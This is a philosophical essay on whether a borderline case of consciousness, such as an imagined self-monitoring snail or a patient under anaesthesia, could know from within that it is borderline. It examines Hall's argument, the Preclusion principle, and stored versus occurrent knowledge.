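# Can a being know from within that it is a borderline case of consciousness?

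## What is a borderline case of consciousness, and what would it be to know that one is such a case?

A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Nearly everyone agrees that humans and dogs are conscious in this sense and rocks are not. Some philosophers think that there is no sharp line between the two groups, and that borderline cases of consciousness exist or could exist. A borderline case is a being for which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is something it is like to be it. Candidates include garden snails, human fetuses at some stage of development, and patients coming out of general anaesthesia. Philosophers dispute whether any such beings exist. A less familiar question is whether a borderline being could know from within that it is one.

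### Consciousness and vagueness

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, thinks it best to define phenomenal consciousness by example. His positive examples include the visual sensations you have when you look around a room, the mild pain of pinching the back of your hand, and the thoughts or images that arise when you wonder whom you would bring back from the dead. Phenomenal consciousness is the obvious property these share, for which Thomas Nagel's 1974 phrase "something it's like" has become standard. The definition also relies on examples of things in the mind that lack this property, at least on the usual view. These include the processing that turns retinal input into shapes, the small adjustments that keep a walker upright, and a person's knowledge that Obama was US President in 2010 while she is not thinking about him.

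In everyday speech, "conscious" can also mean awake, responsive or self-aware. Lee points out in *The Light & the Room* that someone who is dreaming, paralysed or dazed may lack one of these traits while there is still some way it feels to be them. Only the phenomenal sense matters for what follows.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, and the stock example is "bald". Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives Picasso as a clear case of a bald man and the Count of Monte Cristo as a clear case of one who is not. Men with thinning hair fall in between, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald, because neither the concept of baldness nor the way people use the word fixes an exact number of hairs at which it starts to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness therefore distinguishes absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry can settle, from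 the far more common ones that merely resist some particular means of settling them. Lee draws a similar contrast for consciousness. People sometimes describe a coma patient as "borderline conscious" because nobody is sure whether the patient has any experience, but there may be a definite fact that nobody can discover.

Two symbols save a good many words. Δp says that p is determinately true. If p is "Picasso is bald", then Δp. The other symbol, ∇p, says that it is borderline whether p, meaning that neither p nor its negation is determinately true:

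∇p = ¬Δp ∧ ¬Δ¬p

If p is "that man is bald", and the man has a thinning crown with a few strands combed across it, then it is borderline whether p, or ∇p. The definition treats p and not-p alike, so it is borderline whether he is bald exactly when it is borderline whether he is not bald. To believe in borderline consciousness is to believe that, for some being at some time, ∇(it is conscious).

### What borderline consciousness is not

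An experience can be very faint or muddled without being a borderline case of consciousness, because it is still definitely like something to have it. Confusing the two is the most likely mistake. Someone may wake up unsure where they are, with half a dream still going, and a patient going under anaesthetic may hear only a mumble of distant voices, but being in either state is definitely like something. Carruthers says in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that one can be only partly awake, but that it is determinately like something to be partly awake. Lee makes the same point using the popular image of consciousness as a light inside, on which even the dimmest light is on.

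An experience can also be vague in what it presents. Schwitzgebel's example is the speckled hen. One can picture her without picturing any particular number of speckles, yet it determinately feels like something to do so. Lee compares such experiences to an impressionist painting, which depicts its subject imprecisely although the strokes on the canvas are definite. Vagueness about how to classify an experience is no better as evidence of borderline consciousness, because there is an experience however it is classified. Simon, who denies that there are any borderline cases of consciousness, allows in *Vagueness and Zombies* that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle.

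Degrees of consciousness are harder to distinguish from borderline cases, because vague words often depend on a quantity that comes in degrees. Lee suggests that consciousness could be like mass. Some things have more mass than others, but whether a thing has any mass at all is not a matter of degree. In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz (2026) defend calling one creature "more conscious" than another against theorists who think this makes no sense. They argue that "conscious" sometimes functions as a minimal-standard gradable adjective, which applies to anything that has any amount of the relevant quantity. A rod with the slightest bend is bent, for example, whereas a person must pass a vague threshold to be tall. Simon can and does accept this without changing his view. He says that experience may be more or less intense, but that it does not follow that "she is conscious"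 is ever more or less true.

According to Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, though he thinks most theories imply that it does. Even if it does, there may or may not be borderline cases. Conversely, borderline cases seem possible even if consciousness does not come in degrees. Cars, bicycles and buses are plausibly all vehicles to the same extent, as Schwitzgebel observes, yet a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline vehicle.

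### Borderline beings and borderline states

Philosophers call both creatures and their mental states "conscious". Antony (2008), in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, treats these as two concepts and argues that both are sharp. A borderline state is a mental state when it is borderline whether that state is conscious. A borderline being is a being when it is borderline whether it is conscious at all at the time.

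Suppose a woman in her kitchen has stopped attending to the hum of the refrigerator, and perhaps it is borderline whether she still consciously hears it. She is still a clearly conscious being, since she is seeing the worktop and thinking about dinner. A borderline being has no clearly conscious states at that moment. The woman can use clearly conscious thought to consider whether she hears the hum, but a borderline being would have to know that it is borderline without any such thought.

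The words "at the time" also matter, because a surgical patient could be a borderline being for a few seconds and clearly conscious before and after the operation. Schwitzgebel, by contrast, reserves "borderline conscious system" for a system that sometimes enters borderline states but never gets beyond them, as may be true of a snail. The patient is in some ways the more interesting example, because a human adult already has the concepts needed to think "I am a borderline case."

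### Why some philosophers expect borderline cases

Schwitzgebel's argument for borderline consciousness starts from four options that he takes to be exhaustive: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or consciousness is vague and some systems fall in between. The first two are highly counterintuitive, and accepting one of them may not avoid the choice between the other two. For instance, someone who thinks every electron is conscious still has to say which combinations of particles are conscious subjects in their own right, and whether that boundary is sharp.

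Most naturalistic theories ground consciousness in something that comes in degrees, which favours vagueness over a sharp line. On global workspace theory, a state is conscious when its information is available widely enough across the brain, to systems such as memory, speech and planning. The theory gives no reason to expect an exact threshold for "widely enough". Lee has a cruder version of the same worry. Suppose someone removes one atom at a time from your brain until your skull is empty. You are determinately conscious at the start and determinately not conscious at the end, so if there are no borderline cases, at some point the loss of one atom takes you from conscious to not conscious.

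Defenders of a sharp line can reply that nature contains sudden changes, as when water freezes or an overloaded beam snaps. Schwitzgebel answers that many of water's properties change together when it freezes, and he finds no evidence that this always happens in falling asleep, in fetal development or along the range of animal species. If consciousness switched on while little else in the brain changed, it would be disconnected from its physical basis and from the evidence researchers use to detect it. The line could mark only the arrival of a tiny speck of experience, which would explain why little else changes, but it is hard to say which animal has the speck. A lizard has complex vision, and if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a grey dot.

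Even Schwitzgebel admits to feeling the opposing intuition, that a creature is either conscious or not. Simon compares consciousness to a light, which is on if it glows at all. When we try to imagine passing from dreamless sleep into a dream, we picture no experience and then some experience, and even a partial experience would already be an experience. Schwitzgebel thinks this shows less than it seems to, and he rejects the charge that borderline consciousness is inconceivable.

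The graded physical basis of consciousness does not by itself show that consciousness is graded too, because one could start from the premise that consciousness is sharp and argue against materialism. Simon concludes that if consciousness is sharp while everything physical shades off gradually, materialism has a problem. Schwitzgebel concedes that a philosopher who is sure enough of the sharpness could give up the relevant kind of naturalism. Carruthers holds that phenomenal consciousness is all-or-nothing in humans, where neural activity either reaches the threshold for brain-wide broadcast or does not, but that there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals have it. He argues that the concepts people form from their own case do not determine how to apply them to a mind that only partly resembles a human one.

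### Conscious or not conscious

Theories of vagueness disagree about what it means for a sentence to be "neither determinately true nor determinately false". Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can locate. On their view, an exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, and borderline men are too close to the cut-off for anyone to know which side they are on. Supervaluationists think that there are many acceptable ways to make "bald" precise and that nothing singles out one of them. On their view, a sentence is determinately true if it is true on all of these ways, and borderline if it is true on some and false on others.

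These are very different pictures, and yet both preserve the classical law that every man is either bald or not bald. For the epistemicist this is because one of the two is simply the case. For the supervaluationist it is because the whole sentence "he is bald or he is not bald" comes out true however one sharpens the word, even when neither half does so reliably. (The two differ further down. As Simon notes, epistemicists keep the classical rules of inference as well, and supervaluationists reject some of them. Certain many-valued theories reject even some of the classical laws.)

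The same goes for consciousness. In classical logic, a borderline being is either conscious or not conscious, but it is indeterminate which. Borderline consciousness is therefore not a third condition with a feel of its own, though the word "borderline" can suggest one. If it is borderline whether a patient is conscious, it does not follow that she is not conscious.

Epistemicists hold that, strictly speaking, there is no indeterminacy in the world, so Schwitzgebel restates the dispute for them. They can ask whether "conscious" is more like "green", whose boundaries are hard to find and not much worth finding, or more like "in the ground state orbital", which (quantum superposition aside) plainly either applies to an electron or doesn't.

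### Knowing that one is a borderline case

Simon gives an income of about $200,000 a year as a borderline case of "rich" in some contexts. A man who earns that much may know his salary and debts to the cent, yet he seems to know neither that he is rich nor that he isn't, and another bank statement wouldn't help. The general principle, Preclusion, is that if anyone is in a position to know that p, then it is not borderline whether p. Both of the theories above can explain this principle. An epistemicist can say that even if the man's belief that he is rich were true, it would be true by luck, because he has no way to tell which side of the unknown cutoff his income falls on. A supervaluationist can say that knowledge requires determinate truth, and that there is no determinate truth about whether he is rich.

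Given Preclusion, someone who is clearly a borderline case of being rich can still know that it is borderline whether he is rich (∇p), even though he can know neither that he is rich (p) nor that he is not (not-p). The question about consciousness concerns the same kind of knowledge. Let p now be "I am conscious". A being that is borderline conscious can know neither p nor not-p, but this alone does not stop it from knowing ∇p.

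The term "borderline" is itself vague. The philosopher Geoffrey Hall gives the example of ceasing to be a child. There was no exact moment when this happened, only a stretch of time during which it was borderline whether one was still a child. That stretch had no exact first moment either, so at some times it was borderline whether one was a borderline case. This is higher-order vagueness, written ∇∇p. Putting ∇p in place of p in Preclusion shows that whenever ∇∇p, nobody is in a position to know that ∇p. So some borderline beings could not know their status, for reasons that are not specific to consciousness. The question is therefore worth asking only about beings that are clearly borderline.

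Knowing from within that one is a borderline case differs from learning it through testimony or theory. Schwitzgebel imagines having a finished global workspace theory on which a workspace of size X is determinately conscious and one of size X−1000 is determinately not, with no sudden jump between them. He could then point to a workspace of size X−360 as a candidate for the grey area. A neuroscientist with such a theory might examine a half-woken patient and tell her that she is a borderline case, and if the patient could take this in, she might come to know it by testimony. Knowledge from within is present-tense and first-person, and the being has it because of its own current condition, without relying on what others say or on a theory it learned beforehand. People ordinarily know that they are in pain in this way. The thought in question is therefore "I am a borderline case now", not "creatures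 like me are borderline cases" or "I must have been one a minute ago".

Finally, knowledge can be occurrent or dispositional. Occurrent knowledge is in use now, for example in a thought someone is having. Dispositional knowledge is stored and available but not in use, like the fact about Obama until somebody mentions him. Hall's argument depends on this distinction. He holds that knowledge of one's own borderline status would have to be occurrent and that occurrent states require consciousness, so a borderline being could at best borderline-know that it is borderline.

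## What is the argument that a borderline being could not determinately know its status?

A man who earns about $200,000 a year can know that he is a borderline case of being rich, because knowing things does not require being rich. Borderline consciousness may be different. If a being has to be conscious to know its own status from within, and it is borderline whether the being is conscious, then it would seem to be borderline whether the being knows. Hall gives an argument of this kind in *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022). Hall defends borderline consciousness there and uses the argument to help explain why nobody has found a clear case of it. There seems to be no published reply to this part of the paper.

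### A snail that monitors itself

Schwitzgebel's blog post *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) starts from the possibility that there is "kind of something it's like" to be a garden snail. Nobody knows whether real snails are borderline cases, but we can imagine a snail-like animal that is. Its nervous system passes signals from its eyes and skin to the parts that control feeding and movement, just widely enough to make it borderline whether the animal is conscious. We can also suppose that it is a clear borderline case, since Preclusion alone would keep an unclear one from knowing its status.

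The snail also has a monitor, a small group of cells that responds to how widely signals spread through the rest of its nervous system. When signals spread to the intermediate extent that makes the snail a borderline case, these cells fire in a distinctive rhythm, and the snail stays in its shell until the rhythm stops. Does the snail then know that it is a borderline case?

Knowledge may not require language, so the snail might know this even though it could not put the thought into words. In *Phenomenal Properties Are Luminous Properties*, Hall is sympathetic to the view that knowing a fact is, roughly, being able to base one's actions on it. Someone who sees a car coming can act on that fact, and so can an animal. He also points out that a person can know that she feels like *this* while unsure whether "pain" is the right word for it, and that if she is in fact in pain, she knows that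 she is in pain.

The snail stays in its shell because its signals are spreading to a middling extent, so it is at least a candidate for self-knowledge. We can suppose that if the rhythm amounts to knowledge of anything, it is knowledge that the snail is a borderline case. A reader who finds this too generous can think instead of a patient waking from an anaesthetic, who has all the concepts the snail lacks. Hall's argument applies to both in the same way.

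### Hall's argument

In classical logic the snail is either conscious or not conscious, and Hall considers the two possibilities in turn.

Suppose that the snail is not conscious. Hall assumes that knowledge of one's own borderline status would have to be occurrent, and that unconscious things have no occurrent states. So the snail does not know its status. The restriction to occurrent knowledge matters because unconscious beings can know a great deal dispositionally. Hall allows that there could be knowers at a time when nobody is conscious, for instance if everyone were in a dreamless sleep.

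"Occurrent" must also mean more than "happening now". The monitor's rhythm is happening now, but so is the snail's digestion, which is not a mental state. On Hall's assumptions, the rhythm in an unconscious snail steers its behaviour without being a thought or any other occurrent mental state.

Now suppose that the snail is conscious. Then its rhythm may well be a thought, or something like one, and nothing so far rules out that it is knowledge. But the snail is a borderline case, so it is not determinately conscious. Since occurrent states require consciousness, it is not determinately in any occurrent state. The knowledge would have to be occurrent, so the snail does not determinately have it. At best, it is borderline whether the snail knows that it is a borderline case.

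So whether or not the snail is conscious, it does not determinately know its status. Readers who reject the classical law that it must be one or the other can rely on the shorter version below, which does not use that law.

### Knowing that one is conscious and knowing that one is borderline

The claim that the knowledge has to be occurrent is an extra premise, and Hall states it for knowledge "that one is conscious". Taken literally, the premise covers the wrong knowledge, because by Preclusion a borderline being lacks that knowledge anyway, whether occurrent or stored. The being might still hope to know that it is *borderline whether* it is conscious, and the argument works only if that knowledge has to be occurrent. The simplest repair is to read the premise as covering any knowledge from within of where one stands with respect to consciousness, including the knowledge that one is a borderline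 case.

The repaired premise is harder to support than the literal one. In the earlier paper, Hall argues that phenomenal properties such as being in pain are luminous, meaning that having such a property entails knowing that one has it. He also suggests that being in pain and knowing that one is in pain are the same thing. If this is true of consciousness in general, then knowing that one is conscious is the same as being conscious, and nobody could retain that knowledge through a dreamless sleep. This reasoning does not extend to knowing that one is a borderline case. Being borderline does not feel any particular way, so it is not a phenomenal property, and a being would have to come to know it in some other way.

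Luminosity is also a problem for what Hall says about a snail that is conscious but not determinately so. A footnote to the earlier paper gives the reasoning. If being conscious is luminous, then a conscious snail knows that it is conscious. By Preclusion, it is then not borderline whether the snail is conscious, so it is determinately conscious. The same holds for any being, so none could be conscious without being determinately so. Hall counted this in favour of luminosity, since it would explain why, as Antony and Simon maintain, consciousness has no borderline cases. In *Is Consciousness Vague?* he defends the opposite conclusion.

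One might try to resist the argument by denying that consciousness itself is luminous. Hall notes in another footnote that being F-or-G may not be luminous even if being F and being G both are, because someone who knows that she is F must make a further inference to know that she is F or G. So if consciousness is understood as having some phenomenal property or other, it might not be luminous even though every specific phenomenal property is.

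The conflict remains, however. Suppose that the snail is conscious because it is in pain. If pain is luminous, the snail knows that it is in pain, and by Preclusion it is determinately in pain. It is determinate that anything in pain is conscious, so the snail is determinately conscious. Anyone who allows for beings that are conscious but not determinately so must therefore give up either Preclusion or the luminosity of phenomenal properties. Hall's argument allows for such beings, but neither claim is among its premises.

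### A shorter version

The following is a reconstruction and not Hall's own wording. Let C be "the snail is conscious", and let K be "the snail knows from within that it is borderline whether it is conscious". If this knowledge has to be occurrent, and only conscious beings have occurrent states, then the snail knows its status only if it is conscious, or K → C. Suppose that this conditional is not just true but determinately true. The argument then takes four lines:

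1. Δ(K → C). It is determinate that the snail knows its status only if it is conscious.
2. If Δ(K → C) and ΔK, then ΔC. So if the snail determinately knew its status, it would be determinately conscious.
3. ∇C, and therefore ¬ΔC. The snail is a borderline case, so it is not determinately conscious.
4. Therefore ¬ΔK. The snail does not determinately know its status.

Line 2 applies the general principle that whatever determinately follows from a determinate truth is also determinate. Supervaluationists can accept this principle because if K → C and K both hold on every acceptable way of making the vague words precise, then so does C. Epistemicists can argue similarly that if K → C and K both hold wherever the sharp boundary might lie, for all anyone could know, then so does C.

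Unlike Hall's version, this shorter one does not use reasoning by cases, which here means working out separately what follows if the snail is conscious and what follows if it is not. It therefore avoids an issue for supervaluationists, who have reason to be careful with such reasoning when "determinately" is involved. On a common version of their view, one may infer "he is determinately bald" from "he is bald", and "he is determinately not bald" from "he is not bald". Since every man is either bald or not bald, unrestricted reasoning by cases would show that every man is determinately one or the other, and there would be no borderline cases of baldness. Hall's argument does not contain this mistake, because Hall never infers that the snail is determinately conscious from the assumption that it is conscious.

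It also shows that the argument depends little on what the snail is trying to know. If K is instead "the snail is thinking that there is lettuce ahead", and thinking requires consciousness, the same four lines show that the snail does not determinately think this. So a borderline being does not determinately have any occurrent thoughts, whether about lettuce or about itself. Similarly, someone who is a borderline case of being alive does not determinately do anything that only the living can do. The subject matter is relevant only to the premise that the knowledge has to be occurrent. Perhaps a snail could have stored knowledge of where the lettuce grows, but Hall's argument requires that knowledge of its own borderline status be occurrent.

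### What follows and what does not

The conclusion is that no borderline being determinately knows from within that it is one (∇C → ¬ΔK). Either the being determinately does not know, as is presumably true of a borderline snail without a monitor, or it is borderline whether the being knows, which is the closest to knowledge that Hall's argument allows.

Even if no borderline being determinately knows its status, one may still know it, just as a man who is not determinately bald may still be bald. Suppose there are only two acceptable ways to make "conscious" precise. On the stricter one, the snail is not conscious and its rhythm is not knowledge, while on the looser one, the snail is conscious and its rhythm is the knowledge that it is a borderline case. The snail would then be right about itself, because being conscious on one and not on the other is what makes it borderline. On both, the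 snail knows its status only if it is conscious, as Hall requires, and since it is indeterminate whether the snail is conscious, it is also indeterminate whether it knows.

A supervaluationist would say that "the snail knows its status" is neither true nor false. An epistemicist would say that one of the two descriptions is correct, and that if it is the second, the snail knows its status. On either view, nobody could cite the snail as a known example of a borderline being that knows its status, because Preclusion rules out knowing that the snail knows its status while it is borderline whether it does.

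The argument also implies that being a borderline case is not luminous. If it were, every borderline being would know that it was one. If that held determinately, a clear borderline case such as the snail would determinately know its status, which the argument rules out. So even if nobody can be in pain without knowing it, a being could be a borderline case of consciousness without determinately knowing that it is one.

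The argument also does not show that there are no borderline beings. Assuming that one exists leads to a limit on what that being determinately knows, not to a contradiction. An argument against borderline consciousness would need the further premise that some borderline being, perhaps one with an excellent monitor, would determinately know its status. Someone might find this premise plausible because consciousness seems never to be hidden from the being that has it, but Hall's premises give a reason to deny that this holds for borderline beings, even if it holds for determinately conscious ones. The argument also leaves open what an outside observer could know about the snail, about which Hall makes a separate claim.

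### What the argument assumes

The shorter version rests on four premises:

1. A being's knowledge from within that it is borderline whether it is conscious has to be occurrent.
2. Only conscious beings have occurrent mental states.
3. Premises 1 and 2 are determinately true.
4. Whatever determinately follows from a determinate truth is itself determinate.

Hall's own version also uses the classical law that the snail is either conscious or not. Neither version depends on a particular theory of consciousness, and both epistemicists and supervaluationists can accept the reasoning.

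Premise 3 is easy to overlook. The plain truth of premises 1 and 2 is enough to show that the snail does not know its status if the snail is not conscious, but not if it is conscious. "Occurrent" and "know" are vague too, and there might be an acceptable way to make them precise on which the snail's rhythm counts as occurrent knowledge although the snail does not count as conscious. Premise 2 would then not be determinately true. The rhythm might even count as occurrent knowledge on every acceptable way of doing so, and the snail would then determinately know that it was a borderline case.

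To rule this out, Hall has to hold that where we draw the line for one vague word fixes where we draw it for the other, as with "child" and "childhood". Wherever we say a person stops being a child, her childhood ends there too. Such a link between "occurrent thought" and "conscious" is plausible if being conscious is part of what it is to have an occurrent thought, but much less plausible if the two merely go together in the creatures we know about.

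Premise 1 needs its own defence, because the view of knowledge that Hall finds attractive in the earlier paper does not support it. On that view, knowing a fact is being able to base one's actions on it. The snail stays in its shell because of the condition that makes it a borderline case, so it could apparently know its status without being conscious at all. Hall therefore has to find a difference between knowing one's own present status from within and knowing the many things a sleeper knows.

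## Must the knowledge be occurrent, or would stored knowledge do?

A woman in a dreamless sleep still knows her own name. If knowledge of one's own borderline status could be stored in memory in the same way, a borderline being might determinately know that it is borderline, because Hall's argument applies only to knowledge that requires consciousness.

### Stored beliefs and dispositions to believe

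The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the difference between occurrent and dispositional belief with Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this occurrently when the thought crosses his mind, which is seldom, and dispositionally the rest of the time. The same contrast exists outside the mind. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, but only if she would run one under some conditions. On a common picture, memory is a kind of warehouse, where Harry stores a representation of plaid ties as hideous and retrieves it when he has to buy someone a present. Most philosophers treat knowledge as a kind of belief, so stored knowledge is a stored belief that is also true and well founded.

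Not everything a person would agree to is already stored. If you count the letters in "anaesthetist", you will come to believe that there are twelve. You probably did not believe this a minute ago, even if you have known how to spell the word for years. Robert Audi's 1994 paper "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" draws the distinction. Someone with a dispositional belief already holds it and only has to recall it, whereas someone with a disposition to believe is ready to form a belief she does not yet hold. Daniel Dennett suggested that people implicitly believe whatever they could swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs, for example that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, and so on. The boundary is fuzzy, since swiftness comes in degrees.

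If knowledge requires belief, a borderline patient has stored knowledge of her status only if she already holds the belief. It is not enough that she would get the answer right if she considered the question, because on Audi's distinction that gives her only a disposition to believe. Considering the question is also an occurrent act, and on Hall's premises she does not determinately perform any such act.

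### The anaesthetist

Suppose an anaesthetist is about to have an operation herself. She has learned a correct theory of consciousness, according to which patients are clearly conscious when the concentration of a certain drug in the brain is below one level, clearly unconscious above a higher level, and borderline in between. At 8:30 she checks how the pump will deliver the drug, allows for her weight, and works out that at 9:04 she will be in the middle of the borderline range. She is right and has good reasons, so at 8:30 she knows that she will be a borderline case at 9:04.

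At 9:04 she still knows it. Patients usually wake from an anaesthetic with their old knowledge intact, and it would be odd to say that she lost this knowledge at 9:02 and regained it an hour later without anyone telling her again. Someone who thinks that a belief is justified only by what is before the mind at the time might disagree, but they would have to say that sleepers know almost nothing or else explain how memory preserves justification. That explanation would presumably apply to the anaesthetist too.

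The anaesthetist is therefore a borderline being who determinately knows that she is one. Hall's argument does not apply to her, because she can have this knowledge whether or not she is conscious. Preclusion is no obstacle either, because she is a clear borderline case.

The anaesthetist's case shows that "no borderline being can know that it is borderline" is false unless we restrict the kind of knowledge involved. The restriction must require something that the anaesthetist lacks. The case is not a counterexample to Hall, who was discussing a more intimate kind of self-knowledge.

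### What the anaesthetist lacks

She lacks, among other things, the thought "now". She knows that she is a borderline case at 9:04, but she does not know that it is 9:04. Similarly, a passenger may know that her train leaves at 9:04 and still miss it because her watch has stopped. If the anaesthetist had a body clock that kept accurate time throughout the operation, she would have everything she needs to conclude "I am a borderline case now", but unless her brain combined the time with the forecast, she would only be disposed to believe it.

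Her knowledge also does not depend on her present condition. If the pump had run too fast and made her fully unconscious by 9:04, the same belief would still have been in her memory, but it would have been false. Finally, she got the knowledge from outside, by applying a theory to the pump.

By definition, her knowledge is not "from within", because she relies on a theory and is insensitive to her present condition. But these facts concern where the knowledge comes from, and they do not show that knowledge from within must be occurrent. A woman absorbed in a novel knows that she is sitting down, although she is not thinking about it. Nobody told her, and she would stop believing it if she stood up. Her knowledge is dispositional, yet it is present-tense, first-person and based on her own current condition. So the missing "now" does not require an occurrent thought either. People can store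 beliefs about the present as long as something keeps those beliefs up to date.

A borderline being could have something similar. Suppose the snail's monitor sets a marker in memory when signals spread to the intermediate extent that makes the snail a borderline case, and clears the marker when they spread further or die down. Until it is cleared, the marker stays in memory, but the snail uses it only when it might leave its shell. We could imagine the same mechanism in a patient. If the marker amounts to a belief that one is a borderline case, it could be stored knowledge from within. Hall's claim that the knowledge "would have to be occurrent" therefore doesn't follow from the definition of "from within" or from what the anaesthetist lacks.

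One could define knowledge from within more strictly. Macdonald (2008), in *Consciousness, Self-Consciousness, and Authoritative Self-Knowledge*, discusses people's knowledge of the thoughts they are consciously thinking. They need no evidence for it, and they have an authority about these thoughts that other people lack. Someone who learns about her own mental states from evidence, as an observer would, does not have this authority. Macdonald's main cases involve two conscious states, a thought and a second thought about it. If only such cases counted as knowledge from within, Hall's premise would be true by definition.

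But this definition might exclude knowledge of one's borderline status for a different reason. Macdonald compares authoritative self-knowledge to seeing that an apple is red. A person can see the redness directly, but she cannot directly see that a liquid is H2O, even if she knows that it is. Being a borderline case seems more like being H2O, since it does not feel any particular way. If so, no being has direct access to its own borderline status, whether or not thought requires consciousness.

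### Knowledge that nobody could clearly think

A better defence of Hall's premise starts from the fact that people can normally bring stored knowledge to mind. At noon, the anaesthetist can think "I was a borderline case at 9:04" and be right. The marker is different, because its content is "I am a borderline case now". If occurrent thought requires consciousness, anyone who determinately thinks this is determinately conscious, so the thought is false.

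A comparable case is "I am not thinking about elephants", which was presumably true of you a moment ago. It sounds wrong to say that you knew it, perhaps because you could not have brought it to mind without making it false. If stored knowledge must be something one could clearly think while it is true, then the marker is not knowledge, and a borderline being that hopes to know its status from within has only its occurrent thoughts to rely on.

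This defence is not conclusive, because the elephant example has another explanation. Nothing in you was keeping track of whether you were thinking about elephants, and nothing you did depended on it. The snail has a marker that does track its condition, and it stays in its shell because of that marker. This looks like enough for knowledge on the action-based view that Hall finds attractive. Likewise, when the woman with the novel leans back to turn a page, she relies on the fact that she is sitting, whether or not she thinks about it.

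Hall could respond that using knowledge is a way of having it occurrently. On the warehouse picture, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it, a belief becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it for use in reasoning or planning. Whether retrieval can happen without consciousness is a separate dispute. Even if it cannot, the marker remains stored between uses and still counts as knowledge during that time.

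So the premise depends on whether stored knowledge must be available to thought or only to action. If being available to action is enough, the premise is false for any being that can have stored knowledge. The patient plainly can have it, but it is less certain that the snail can.

### Can a being that was never clearly conscious have stored knowledge?

The patient has had years of clearly conscious life in which to acquire beliefs. Suppose the snail has never been more than a borderline case. Whether it can have stored knowledge depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about how closely belief is tied to consciousness.

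According to John Searle's connection principle, every unconscious mental state that is about something must be at least potentially conscious. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument for it. A belief is about its object under some aspect. Someone may believe that the evening star is beautiful without believing that the morning star is, although both are the planet Venus. Searle holds that when she is not thinking about it, her belief is only a state of her neurons, and that nothing about the neurons makes it a belief about the evening star rather than the morning star. It is about the evening star only because it would be if it became conscious, so it must be able to become conscious. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, calls this a dispositional theory, on which unconscious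 states exist as dispositions to produce conscious ones.

Kriegel notes that in the weakest sense of "able", even an amoeba is arguably able to be conscious, so the principle would exclude nothing. He suggests a stricter sense, in which the laws of psychology must permit the state to become conscious. The anaesthetist's forecast meets this condition, since she consciously thought it at 8:30. A patient's marker could meet it too, because she could consciously think "I am a borderline case now", even if she would then be wrong.

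The snail is a harder case. Suppose the laws of snail psychology never let signals spread beyond the intermediate extent. The snail's marker can then become conscious only if we draw the line for "conscious" low enough, so it is borderline whether the marker is potentially conscious. If the connection principle is determinately true, the snail does not determinately have any stored beliefs, and so does not determinately have stored knowledge. Hall's argument does not use the connection principle, but adding it would extend the conclusion from the snail's thoughts to its memory.

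Searle's argument also raises a doubt about what the marker represents. "I am a borderline case of consciousness" and "my signals are spreading to an intermediate extent" could describe the same condition of the snail under different aspects. We have assumed that the marker represents the first, but on Searle's view the snail's neurons could not by themselves make it represent the first rather than the second.

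Many philosophers reject the connection principle. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is the Connection Principle?*, object that Searle's only argument for it is that he can think of nothing else that would distinguish states that are really about something from states that merely seem to be. Kriegel poses a dilemma about how conscious thoughts get their aspects. If the aspects come from some natural relation between the brain and the world, unconscious states could presumably stand in that relation too. If they come from something non-natural, a naturalist can't use Searle's argument. *Searle and the "Deep Unconscious"* (1996) answers Searle with Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which explains what a state is about without mentioning consciousness.

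Even without the connection principle, the snail's marker might not have precise enough content. Kriegel describes a fish that detects a whale and flees. There may be no fact about whether the fish's brain state carries the information that a whale is coming or a collection of whale parts is, but the state still explains why the fish flees. Likewise, the marker could explain why the snail stays in its shell even if there is no fact about whether the marker represents consciousness or only the spread of signals. The snail would then have useful information about itself but no belief that it is a borderline case.

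Smithies (2012), in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, also thinks Searle is wrong to tie representation to consciousness. He argues that there are good empirical grounds for accepting unconscious representation, but that belief and reasoning depend on consciousness because rationality does. A zombie, a being that functions just as we do but has no consciousness, would therefore have no beliefs and be unable to reason. Marasoiu (2016), in *Rationality, Consciousness and Cognition*, sets out the supporting argument that states that play a rational role must be accessible to introspection, and that states accessible to introspection must be either conscious or individuated by their relations to consciousness. On this view, the snail's marker might represent its condition and control its behaviour without being a belief. If all the snail's relations to consciousness are borderline, the marker is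 presumably at best a borderline case of belief.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel uses an example from Gilbert Ryle. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin is ready to tell herself and others so, and to agree when other people say it. If only outward behaviour counts, the snail can determinately have the right dispositions whether or not it is conscious. But it is hard to say which belief those dispositions amount to. Staying in the shell fits "I am a borderline case" no better than it fits "it is dangerous outside", and we can't ask the snail which it means, as we could ask the anaesthetist.

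Many dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, also count dispositions to have private experiences, such as feeling surprised on discovering that one was wrong. The snail is determinately disposed to stay in its shell, but it is at best borderline whether it is disposed to feel surprised. On this version, it might be neither quite right nor quite wrong to say the snail believes it is a borderline case. Smithies has more recently argued that to believe something is to feel conviction about it or be disposed to. If he is right, a snail whose feelings are never more than borderline does not determinately believe anything. The anaesthetist determinately believes her forecast, since she would feel convinced of it if she were awake and thinking about it.

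The snail is most likely to have beliefs if representationalists are right that a belief is a representation that plays the right role in guiding inference and action. A representation need not be conscious to play that role. Fred Dretske suggests that an organism represents a fact if it has a part whose function is to enter a certain state only when that fact obtains, and the part is in that state. Some marine bacteria have internal magnets that guide them down towards water with less oxygen. Dretske does not think the bacteria have beliefs, because he thinks beliefs require many such systems working together, shaped partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regards exactly how many as a terminological question.

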